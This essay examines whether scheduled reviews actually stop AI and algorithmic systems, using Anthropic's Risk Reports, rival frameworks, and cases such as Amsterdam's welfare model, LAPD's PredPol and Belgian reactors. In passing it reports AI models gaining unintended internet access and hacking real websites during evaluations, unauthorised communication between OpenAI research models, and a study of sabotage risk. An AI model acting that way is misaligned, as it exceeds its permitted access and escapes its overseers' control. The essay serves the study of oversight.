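A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. It covers every model the public can use. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic concludes that it could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through misalignment (acting on aims its developers didn't intend) or by automating research. It always covers an internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

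Anthropic sets out the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. The policy names four threats as a minimum: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The report then gives an overall assessment and a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

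Anthropic must also report where its safeguards departed from what the last report described, and which safety goals it missed. If it started using a powerful model internally between two reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is stronger than the list of earlier actions in the agency's specimen record, because Anthropic must reconsider the decision as well as follow up on planned actions.

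The schedule can keep a new model out of Risk Reports for about seven months after its release. This happens if Anthropic releases the model the day after a report's coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later and takes the full six months to publish the next one. Separate analyses partly fill the gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the 30 days start when it makes its determination rather than when the model is first used.

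### Who decides

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

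This is close to letting the manager who bought the benefits model sign its renewal, since nobody has a greater stake in a new model than the chief executive. But the policy makes it harder to hide an objection. The board and the Trust receive the internal feedback along with the decision, at least 200 employees can read the unredacted report, and staff can report policy breaches anonymously.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one case, when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The rule is sensible because any company can make that argument at almost any time. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would presumably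 decide.

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can also request a review at any time. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see nearly all of the report and publish their view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions.

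The reviewers can't block anything, however, and they normally give their verdict after the decision has been made. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have them review the report before the board does.

About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This compliance review could show that a report was late or signed by the wrong people, but it isn't meant to determine whether the report was correct.

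### What in this process could stop a model

| Type of commitment | What Anthropic undertakes | How it could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Publish Risk Reports on schedule, justify the remaining risk, commission outside review in the required case | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or in marginal-risk cases the board and the Trust, refuse approval |
| Dependent on competitors | Delay development and deployment as needed if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic hasn't matched | The condition holds, and Anthropic can't yet make the required safety case or match its competitors |
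| Discretionary | "Strongly consider" a pause in other situations | Executives choose to pause |

Both competitor commitments apply only to highly capable models. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second requires Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards. A third commitment, to adopt any much better safeguard that a competitor has shown to be affordable, doesn't necessarily require a delay.

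These commitments leave out the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic has promised to explain itself in that situation, but it has not promised to wait.

The policy also has no expiry rule. If a Risk Report is six weeks late, Anthropic has broken a commitment, but it can keep running every model. The policy lists capability thresholds, but none of them is a stop criterion. Crossing one calls for better safeguards and stronger arguments.

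### From a promise to pause to a duty to explain

Anthropic's written policy used to be stricter. The 2023 version set required safeguards for different levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

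Anthropic's early policy also required it to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, a lapse it admits along with several others (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which may well be true. The delay had no consequence for any model, as one would expect, since the policy did not make a model's approval expire when its evaluation was late.

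On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, mainly because the overall danger depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic granted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

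*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal post, adds that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

Critics reply that a commitment matters most when the company would prefer to ignore it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. As things stand, thezvi expects Anthropic to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't.

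Anthropic's argument about the world as a whole is serious, but it is a weak rule for reviews because no outsider can test it when a decision depends on it. However, the old pledge may have been worth less than its defenders believe, since the company set that stopping rule for itself, and such rules did little to help the executives with failing products.

### Other companies, Brussels and California

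According to GovAI, policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with four documents as they stood in 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July), and SB 53 as the governor signed it (September).

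| | When a review is due | Record | Who decides | What should stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every three to six months | Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Their refusal, or a competitor condition |
| OpenAI | Before it deploys a model covered by the framework | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Inadequate safeguards, which block release at a "high" capability and also further development at a "critical" one |
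| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Safety case | A company governance body | An inadequate safety case, which blocks release |
| EU code | Before release, then at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Model Report, sent to the EU's AI Office | The company | A risk the company judges unacceptable under criteria it set beforehand |
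| SB 53 | At each release, with a yearly review of the company's framework | Published transparency report | The company | Nothing in the statute itself |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviews happen mainly in response to events, such as a new model or a new capability. They are closer to approval before launch than to a scheduled review, and a model that has passed could run for a long time before anyone had to defend it again. OpenAI's framework also says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

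The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to the design for the benefits agency. Companies that sign must review risk at a set interval, write down their criteria in advance, and not proceed if the risk doesn't meet them. The company still carries out its own reviews, but a regulator receives the result, and the AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

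California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. So if a company writes a firm stop criterion into its framework, California can fine it for ignoring the criterion, which gives the company's lawyers a good reason to leave firm criteria out. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents.

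### What the first two Risk Reports decided

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. The same had happened in March, when METR reviewed a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Outside review affected the document in both cases, but there is no sign that it led to restrictions on a model.

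The second report came out on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic used the whole 30-day allowance. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four threats became more severe, though none was rated above "low". Anthropic raised misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The other increase concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, as TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The filters were off for eleven months, so the problem must have begun before the February report, in which Anthropic missed it. Like the OxRec errors, it went unnoticed through a long period of uneventful use. The disclosure is evidence that regular reports reveal faults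 and that one round of reporting isn't enough.

Anthropic found another fault only because a security incident at OpenAI led it to run a large retrospective check. Its schedule of Risk Reports had not prompted one. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, according to thezvi, and in three incidents they hacked real websites.

Despite the higher ratings, Anthropic didn't slow development broadly. The closest it came to a restriction was having no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which it continued to use internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the model as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. The reason may have been caution, but it may equally have been commercial, or, as thezvi suggests, the model may have been specialised for internal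 work.

Anthropic also had its model Claude review the August assessment. The review described one redacted incident as important and said the company could publish it in some form. Claude was an odd reviewer, since the report was about Claude models, but the review did at least put a disagreement on the record. The Trust could have demanded an independent review but had not done so when the report appeared.

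OpenAI took stronger measures in 2026 in response to an incident. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office to Anthropic, OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run. An internal team had noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated it. A scheduled review in which reviewers had to ask about anomalies might have caught this earlier, but only if the team had recognised what it was seeing.

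### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The policy's threshold for automated research is the closest Anthropic has to a numerical one. A model would meet it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet it if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, reached twice the rate expected without much help from AI and seemed likely to accelerate further.

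Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic added the condition about further acceleration on 8 July. It explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress wouldn't qualify even if AI was doing much of the work. The explanation is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because the change came one week before the coverage date of the August report. The rule suggested for the benefits agency applies a looser limit only to later cases. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to test its July models against the old wording too.

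In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR then examined the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

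The estimate of 1.97 is so close to two that the answer depends almost entirely on the burden of proof. With any realistic uncertainty, the estimate can't show whether the rate is above or below two, so Anthropic would have failed its own test in July under a "continue only if shown acceptable" rule.

Anthropic's filings for its planned public share sale show how quickly the assessment changed. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. All this happened between Risk Reports, and the next one was not due until February 2027.

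Using forecasts is defensible because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it, but outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's wider assessment, saying they could help other developers go faster.

Meeting the threshold didn't stop anything. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications, and the policy's planned response is more security research, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and better alignment testing. It is also unclear whether Anthropic must commission an outside review. That duty applies when a *model* crosses the threshold, and a company can apparently meet the threshold when none of its models does. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

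### Embedded evaluators and a pause on releases

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan for slowing AI development. Under the plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry.

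METR's reviews of the August report give some idea of how better access changes a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed the older terms. METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR also received extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

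Those terms are better, and they produced the figure of 1.97. But the two reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after the report they examined. Embedded evaluators could be much faster, since they would already be on site when a question came up. Access alone may not let them stop a model, though, because it only lets them gather and judge evidence, the first two of the four roles suggested for the benefits agency.

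In his November essay Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and control over the general pace. One proposal is a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model, according to the Russian news outlet RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). This would reverse the default, because the company would have to wait even if nobody objected. But the pause would also end automatically, so unless somebody has to sign a decision on day 90, the model could go ahead even if evaluators had found a serious fault on day 80.

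Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Unlike the June withdrawal of Fable 5, this restriction was not ordered by a government. But Amodei announced it in an essay, not in a Risk Report, and the policy's schedule did not require it that month.

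The pause covers general release, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. In its policy, Anthropic expects the near-term danger from misaligned models to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested. A pause on releases alone would not restrict companies' internal use of models.

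## How often scheduled reviews stop anything

The 2026 stops at Anthropic and OpenAI did not result from scheduled reviews, and neither did most of the well-documented stops of other AI systems. But nobody has properly counted how often scheduled reviews stop a system, and the two studies that come closest had a different purpose.

### Two studies of abandoned systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. They found the cases through incident databases, research articles, web searches and conversations with experts, and chose those with enough public documents to build a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems.

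The study doesn't count scheduled reviews, but it briefly describes each of the 40 cases. None of the descriptions gives a scheduled review of a running system as the reason for a stop. Outsiders usually forced the decision.

| What came before the stop | Examples |
|---|---|
| Court ruling or settlement | Home-care algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, teacher scoring in Houston |
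| Press investigation | Oregon's child-welfare screening tool, two weeks after an Associated Press story; facial recognition in Rite Aid's drugstores |
| Protest | Exam grades that an algorithm assigned in the UK in 2020 |
| Complaints online | Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, two days after a critic's post went viral |
| A check before launch | Missouri's home-care algorithm, during public comment; a New Zealand model of risk to children, during ethics approval |

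The checks in Missouri and New Zealand come closest to a scheduled review because people had to examine the system as a required step, but neither system was in use yet.

Relying on outsiders works worst for systems like the benefits agency's model. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. Arkansas took three years to give up its algorithm. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's algorithm spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

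The study can't show how often reviews stop systems, because it started from systems that had drawn public campaigns. Nobody would campaign against a mediocre model that an agency had quietly retired after a quarterly review, so the study would miss it. If any of the systems it covers had scheduled reviews, those reviews didn't stop them before the campaigns began.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public catalogue of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for entries in which the organisation's response included words such as "suspension" or "scrapped". They found 143 entries and excluded 52, including systems that later came back. Of the remaining 91 abandoned systems, 77 had already been in use.

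Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. Public criticism or other feedback contributed to 45 or 48, legal concerns to 37 or 38, and technical problems, mostly poor performance, to 23 or 26 (the paper's text and summary table give different counts). The paper has no category for reviews. If a planned review had found that a model was inaccurate, the researchers would have filed the case under technical problems, so that category could include a few stops that came from scheduled reviews.

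Dividing 91 by 2,109 gives 4.3%, but this is not the share of harmful systems that anyone stops. Perez's study of a different catalogue checked each incident for a stop and found a stop in about 20% of incidents. The percentage depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a stop and on who filled in the database.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had reached deployment. They cited technical problems, lack of resources and changing priorities far more often than ethics, and most reported no particular process for deciding whether to abandon a project. They also described five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but hadn't. This is a tiny sample of volunteers, but it suggests that organisations drop many AI projects that incident databases don't list, and that they mostly do so informally.

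US federal agencies retired a few high-impact systems around the April 2026 deadline, and those retirements are some of the better evidence that a deadline can prompt an agency to stop using a system. Neither study covers these agencies.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam came closer than any of these to stopping a system at a scheduled review. Its Smart Check model scored applications for social assistance and flagged those worth investigating, much as the benefits agency's model does. The city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that it would run a pilot for a few months in 2023 and then decide whether the new method was better for residents.

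The city had already had one chance to stop the project, in March 2022. Its Participation Council, a body of residents and interest groups that advised on welfare, said the city should drop the project because it would harm people's rights and add little. According to the chronology on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers used this advice to remove potentially discriminatory variables. The project continued with a modified model, which is a common outcome when a body can only advise.

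In the first tests, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers changed how much weight each past case carried in the training data, and the gap almost disappeared.

Amsterdam then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the model had to treat applicants without bias and detect problem applications better and more fairly than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model failed both tests. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were barely more likely to find a real problem. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged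 women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

In its own, more favorable evaluation, the city concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that nobody could determine whether the model discriminated.

In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024. He stopped it because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. That standard put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, so he didn't have to settle which account of the model's accuracy was right. The project team had wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model, and they would have had a good case for getting them if the rule had been "stop if shown to discriminate". It also helped that the pilot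 had ended in September 2023, according to the register, so the model would have stayed off even if the alderman had done nothing.

The pilot's results were plainly important, but other factors may also have contributed to the decision. The ethicist Hans de Zwart had formally advised the city to end the project a few weeks earlier, and the alderman later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a biased pilot. Dutch politicians also remembered the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down a government. The decision was closer to approval before launch than to a review of a system in routine use, and few offices had come to depend on the model. This is a good example of an end date and a required decision working as intended, but in unusually favourable conditions.

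The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which it didn't examine as strictly as the model. By its own analysis, caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the stop was "a bit like no decision". That is a little unfair, since the model had also increased the number of investigations. But a city that stops a model for possible bias should at least set a review date for its replacement. By mid-2025 Amsterdam had postponed its promised report on caseworkers' biases several times.

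### Police forces and hospitals

In Los Angeles, an inspector general reviewed two police programmes that had started in 2011. Under the chronic offender programme, analysts gave people points for factors such as gang membership and past arrests, and each police area circulated a list of at least twelve of these people to its officers. The other programme, PredPol, used commercial software to predict where vehicle crime would occur over the next twelve hours.

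It would be easy to tell this as a story in which a critical review ended both programmes. The dates don't support that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Campaigners publish a critical report. They also ask for an inspector general's review |
| 24 July 2018 | The police commission holds a special meeting on data-driven policing |
| By the end of August 2018 | The department suspends the chronic offender programme |
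| 14 August 2018 | The commission orders the review |
| 12 March 2019 | The inspector general reports |
| 5 April 2019 | The police chief ends the chronic offender bulletins but keeps PredPol |
| 15 April 2020 | The police chief ends PredPol |

MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* records the campaigners' request. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, mentions in a footnote that after the July meeting the department told its areas to stop entering data on chronic offenders. Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* dates the suspension to August. Either way, public pressure had paused the programme more than six months before the inspector general reported.

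The review probably helped to make the pause permanent. According to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, 44% of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and nearly half had never been arrested for a gun crime. The chief ended the bulletins 24 days after the report. But campaigners had pushed for this one-off review, and nobody had scheduled a review in the programme's first seven years.

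The inspector general's main finding on PredPol was that nobody could tell whether it worked. One set of records showed that officers in the Devonshire area spent 3,877 hours in PredPol's predicted hotspots over a year, while another showed 901. For the Harbor area, the same two sets showed 9 hours and 373 hours. About 74% of hotspot visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, and the two hotspots with the most recorded police time contained police facilities.

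At the April meeting, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department wouldn't "push the pause button" until it had evaluated the tool. Chief Michel Moore answered that dropping it would put officers at a disadvantage. The department kept PredPol for another year, based on evidence that couldn't show a benefit. Under a rule of "continue only if shown to work", the department would have stopped using it then.

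BuzzFeed News reported that when Moore ended the program, he blamed the city's finances during the pandemic in his memo, not the activists' concerns. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the inspector general had found a year earlier that the department was getting the software free. Cost may well have been the real reason, but either way the program ended thirteen months after the review.

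In November 2019, Chicago police stopped using their models for predicting who would be involved in a shooting, before the city's inspector general published his concerns about them in January 2020. His office's questions may have hastened the decision, but the published findings can't have caused it.

In 2017 Epic, a US maker of medical records software, launched a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and several hundred hospitals adopted it. Johnson and colleagues recount how outsiders showed, from 2021 onwards, that it was less accurate than reported and raised many false alarms. Epic kept the model but rebuilt it with different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The repair was substantial, but it took about four years and the work of people outside the company. A hospital could have found the problem much sooner by comparing a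 year's warnings with the patients who developed sepsis.

### Medicines and reactors

Older industries have far more experience with scheduled reviews, and most of their reviews also end without a stop. A company that sells a medicine in the European Union has to submit safety reports, by default every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. When the European Medicines Agency's safety committee assesses a report, it can recommend that regulators maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the medicine's authorisation.

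Most assessments of periodic reports on medicines leave the authorisation as it is. A minority end in a variation, typically a new warning or side effect in the product information, and very few end in suspension or revocation. These outcomes understate the effect of the reviews, because regulators usually handle a serious doubt about a medicine in a separate procedure that they can open at any time. If a periodic report first raised the doubt, a resulting suspension or revocation may not be counted as an outcome of the review.

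The low rate is also a poor guide to what reviews of AI should produce. A new medicine has normally been through large trials before it goes on sale. Few AI systems have been tested comparably, so their reviewers should expect to find more problems. The agency can still borrow the idea of a variation, which would let it keep a model in use on new terms as an alternative to stopping it or passing it unchanged.

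In 2012, planned inspections took two Belgian nuclear reactors out of service. Doel 3 had been running since 1982. In June 2012, inspectors used ultrasound to look for cracks just beneath the lining of its pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the reactor core. They found none, but they found about 8,000 signs of other flaws deeper in the steel. In September, inspectors found about 2,000 similar signs at Tihange 2, which has a vessel from the same manufacturer. The likely cause was hydrogen trapped in the steel when the manufacturer forged it. If so, the flaws had been there for about thirty years without causing an incident. The errors in OxRec similarly went unnoticed for seven years.

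Electrabel, the operator, had already shut the reactors down for the inspections and needed the regulator's agreement to restart them. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the reactor was running and the operator could bargain over when to shut it down. The Belgian regulator agreed to a restart in May 2013 but required further tests. In March 2014 one of those tests suggested that radiation weakened steel with such flaws more than expected, so Electrabel shut both reactors down again. The regulator approved a second restart in November 2015, after deciding the vessels were safe. Both reactors then ran until they closed under Belgium's nuclear phase-out law, Doel 3 in September 2022 and Tihange 2 in January 2023.

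Belgium lost more than two years of electricity because of the inspections. The reactors turned out to be safe enough, but nobody could have known that in 2012. The case is weak evidence of how often planned inspections stop reactors, because inspections that find nothing don't become widely known. But it shows that they can find a fault that nobody was looking for and that neither incidents nor monitoring had revealed.

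### Reading a record with no stops

Suppose the benefits agency has held 30 quarterly reviews over seven and a half years and has never stopped its model. If each review had the same chance p of ending in a stop, the chance of no stops in 30 reviews would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the record is compatible with any stop rate from zero to about 10%. For longer records, dividing three by the number of reviews gives nearly the same upper limit as this calculation.

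| Reviews without a stop | Highest stop rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Anthropic's first two Risk Reports stopped no model, but two reports are too few to support a conclusion. Even the agency's 30 reviews may be weaker evidence than 30 independent reviews, because a panel with the same blind spot every quarter would miss the same problems each time.

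The agency can learn more by working out how many stops its criteria should have produced. If the criterion is "continue only if shown to be below 3%" and each audit covers 1,590 claims, a sound model with a true rate of 2% fails one review in five by chance. Its chance of passing 30 times in a row is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. If the agency has no second audit to catch false alarms, a run of 30 straight passes therefore suggests that either the model's true rate is well below 2%, which the audit figures would show, or someone has been rounding down, recounting or ignoring the criterion.

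With audits of 2,610 claims, a sound model fails only one review in twenty. It has about a 21% chance of passing all 30, so that record would be unremarkable if the model stayed sound throughout. But the agency expected a fault about every two years, or nearly four over the period. If faults arrive at random, the chance of having none is only about 2%.

A clean record means very little when the criterion for stopping a system is weak. If the criterion is "stop if shown worse" and each audit covers 200 claims, a model with a true rate of 4% has about a one in five chance of passing eight reviews in a row, which is two years of clean records.

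The agency can begin by having someone from outside apply the written criteria to the figures in all 30 old records and list every review that should have ended in a stop. If even one review on that list has no waiver to explain it, the process failed to stop a system when the criteria required it.

### Testing whether a review can stop the model

Even if the old records are consistent, the agency doesn't know what would happen if the model failed. It can find out with a rehearsal. An outside checker prepares a false case file in which the model clearly fails, perhaps with 56 wrongful holds in 1,600 claims, and puts it in place of the real one. The panel and the senior official know they will get a false file within the next two years, but not when. After the official signs a decision, the checker reveals the test, and IT staff carry out the stop on a test copy of the system. The real file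 then goes through review as usual, so the rehearsal has to start early enough for that review to finish before the model's permission runs out.

Later rehearsals should be harder. In one file, the model might fail only for self-employed claimants. Another might be missing 8% of the outcomes, or include a persuasive note from the head of claims blaming a faulty data feed. At least one false file should show a sound model, because a panel that stopped everything would pass all the other rehearsals.

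A failed rehearsal is more informative than a successful one. If the panel and the official let through even one file that plainly fails, something needs fixing at once. Stopping the model in five rehearsals out of five is weaker evidence, because the true success rate could still be as low as 55%. People may also be more willing to stop a model when they suspect a test, and a false file can't reproduce the pressure of a minister's phone call or a queue of 2,760 unpaid claimants. The panel and the official need to pass rehearsals, but passing doesn't establish that they would stop a real system.

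The agency should also count the reviews that were due, not just those it held. If 40 were due and it held 30, none of which ended in a stop, the ten it missed may well have been the difficult ones. If all ten had ended in a stop, the stop rate would have been 25% rather than zero.

Conditions are another sign that reviews have an effect. Suppose the 30 reviews imposed 24 conditions and the head of claims met 20 of them on time. The other four matter most, because if the model kept running after those deadlines without consequence, the official's conditions were not binding. The conditions should also be substantial. At Doel 3, the regulator demanded a test when it allowed the first restart, and that test led to the second shutdown. A panel could also impose 24 conditions that ask only for minor changes, such as clearer headings on a dashboard.

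Finally, the agency can check whether reviews change what it does. Before each review, the head of claims writes down how the office would use the model next quarter if there were no review, and seals the note. The senior official shouldn't write it, since people tend to stick to what they have written down. If the notes match the signed decisions 30 times out of 30, the reviews probably haven't changed any decisions.

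Reviews that stopped nothing might still have changed behaviour. Staff who know that outsiders will open 260 files in October may repair a data feed in September, and the reviewers will then find nothing wrong. The agency can check for this by comparing repair dates with review dates. If repairs cluster in the weeks before each review, the schedule is having an effect even if no system is stopped, although claimants would be better off if staff made those repairs as soon as they noticed the faults.
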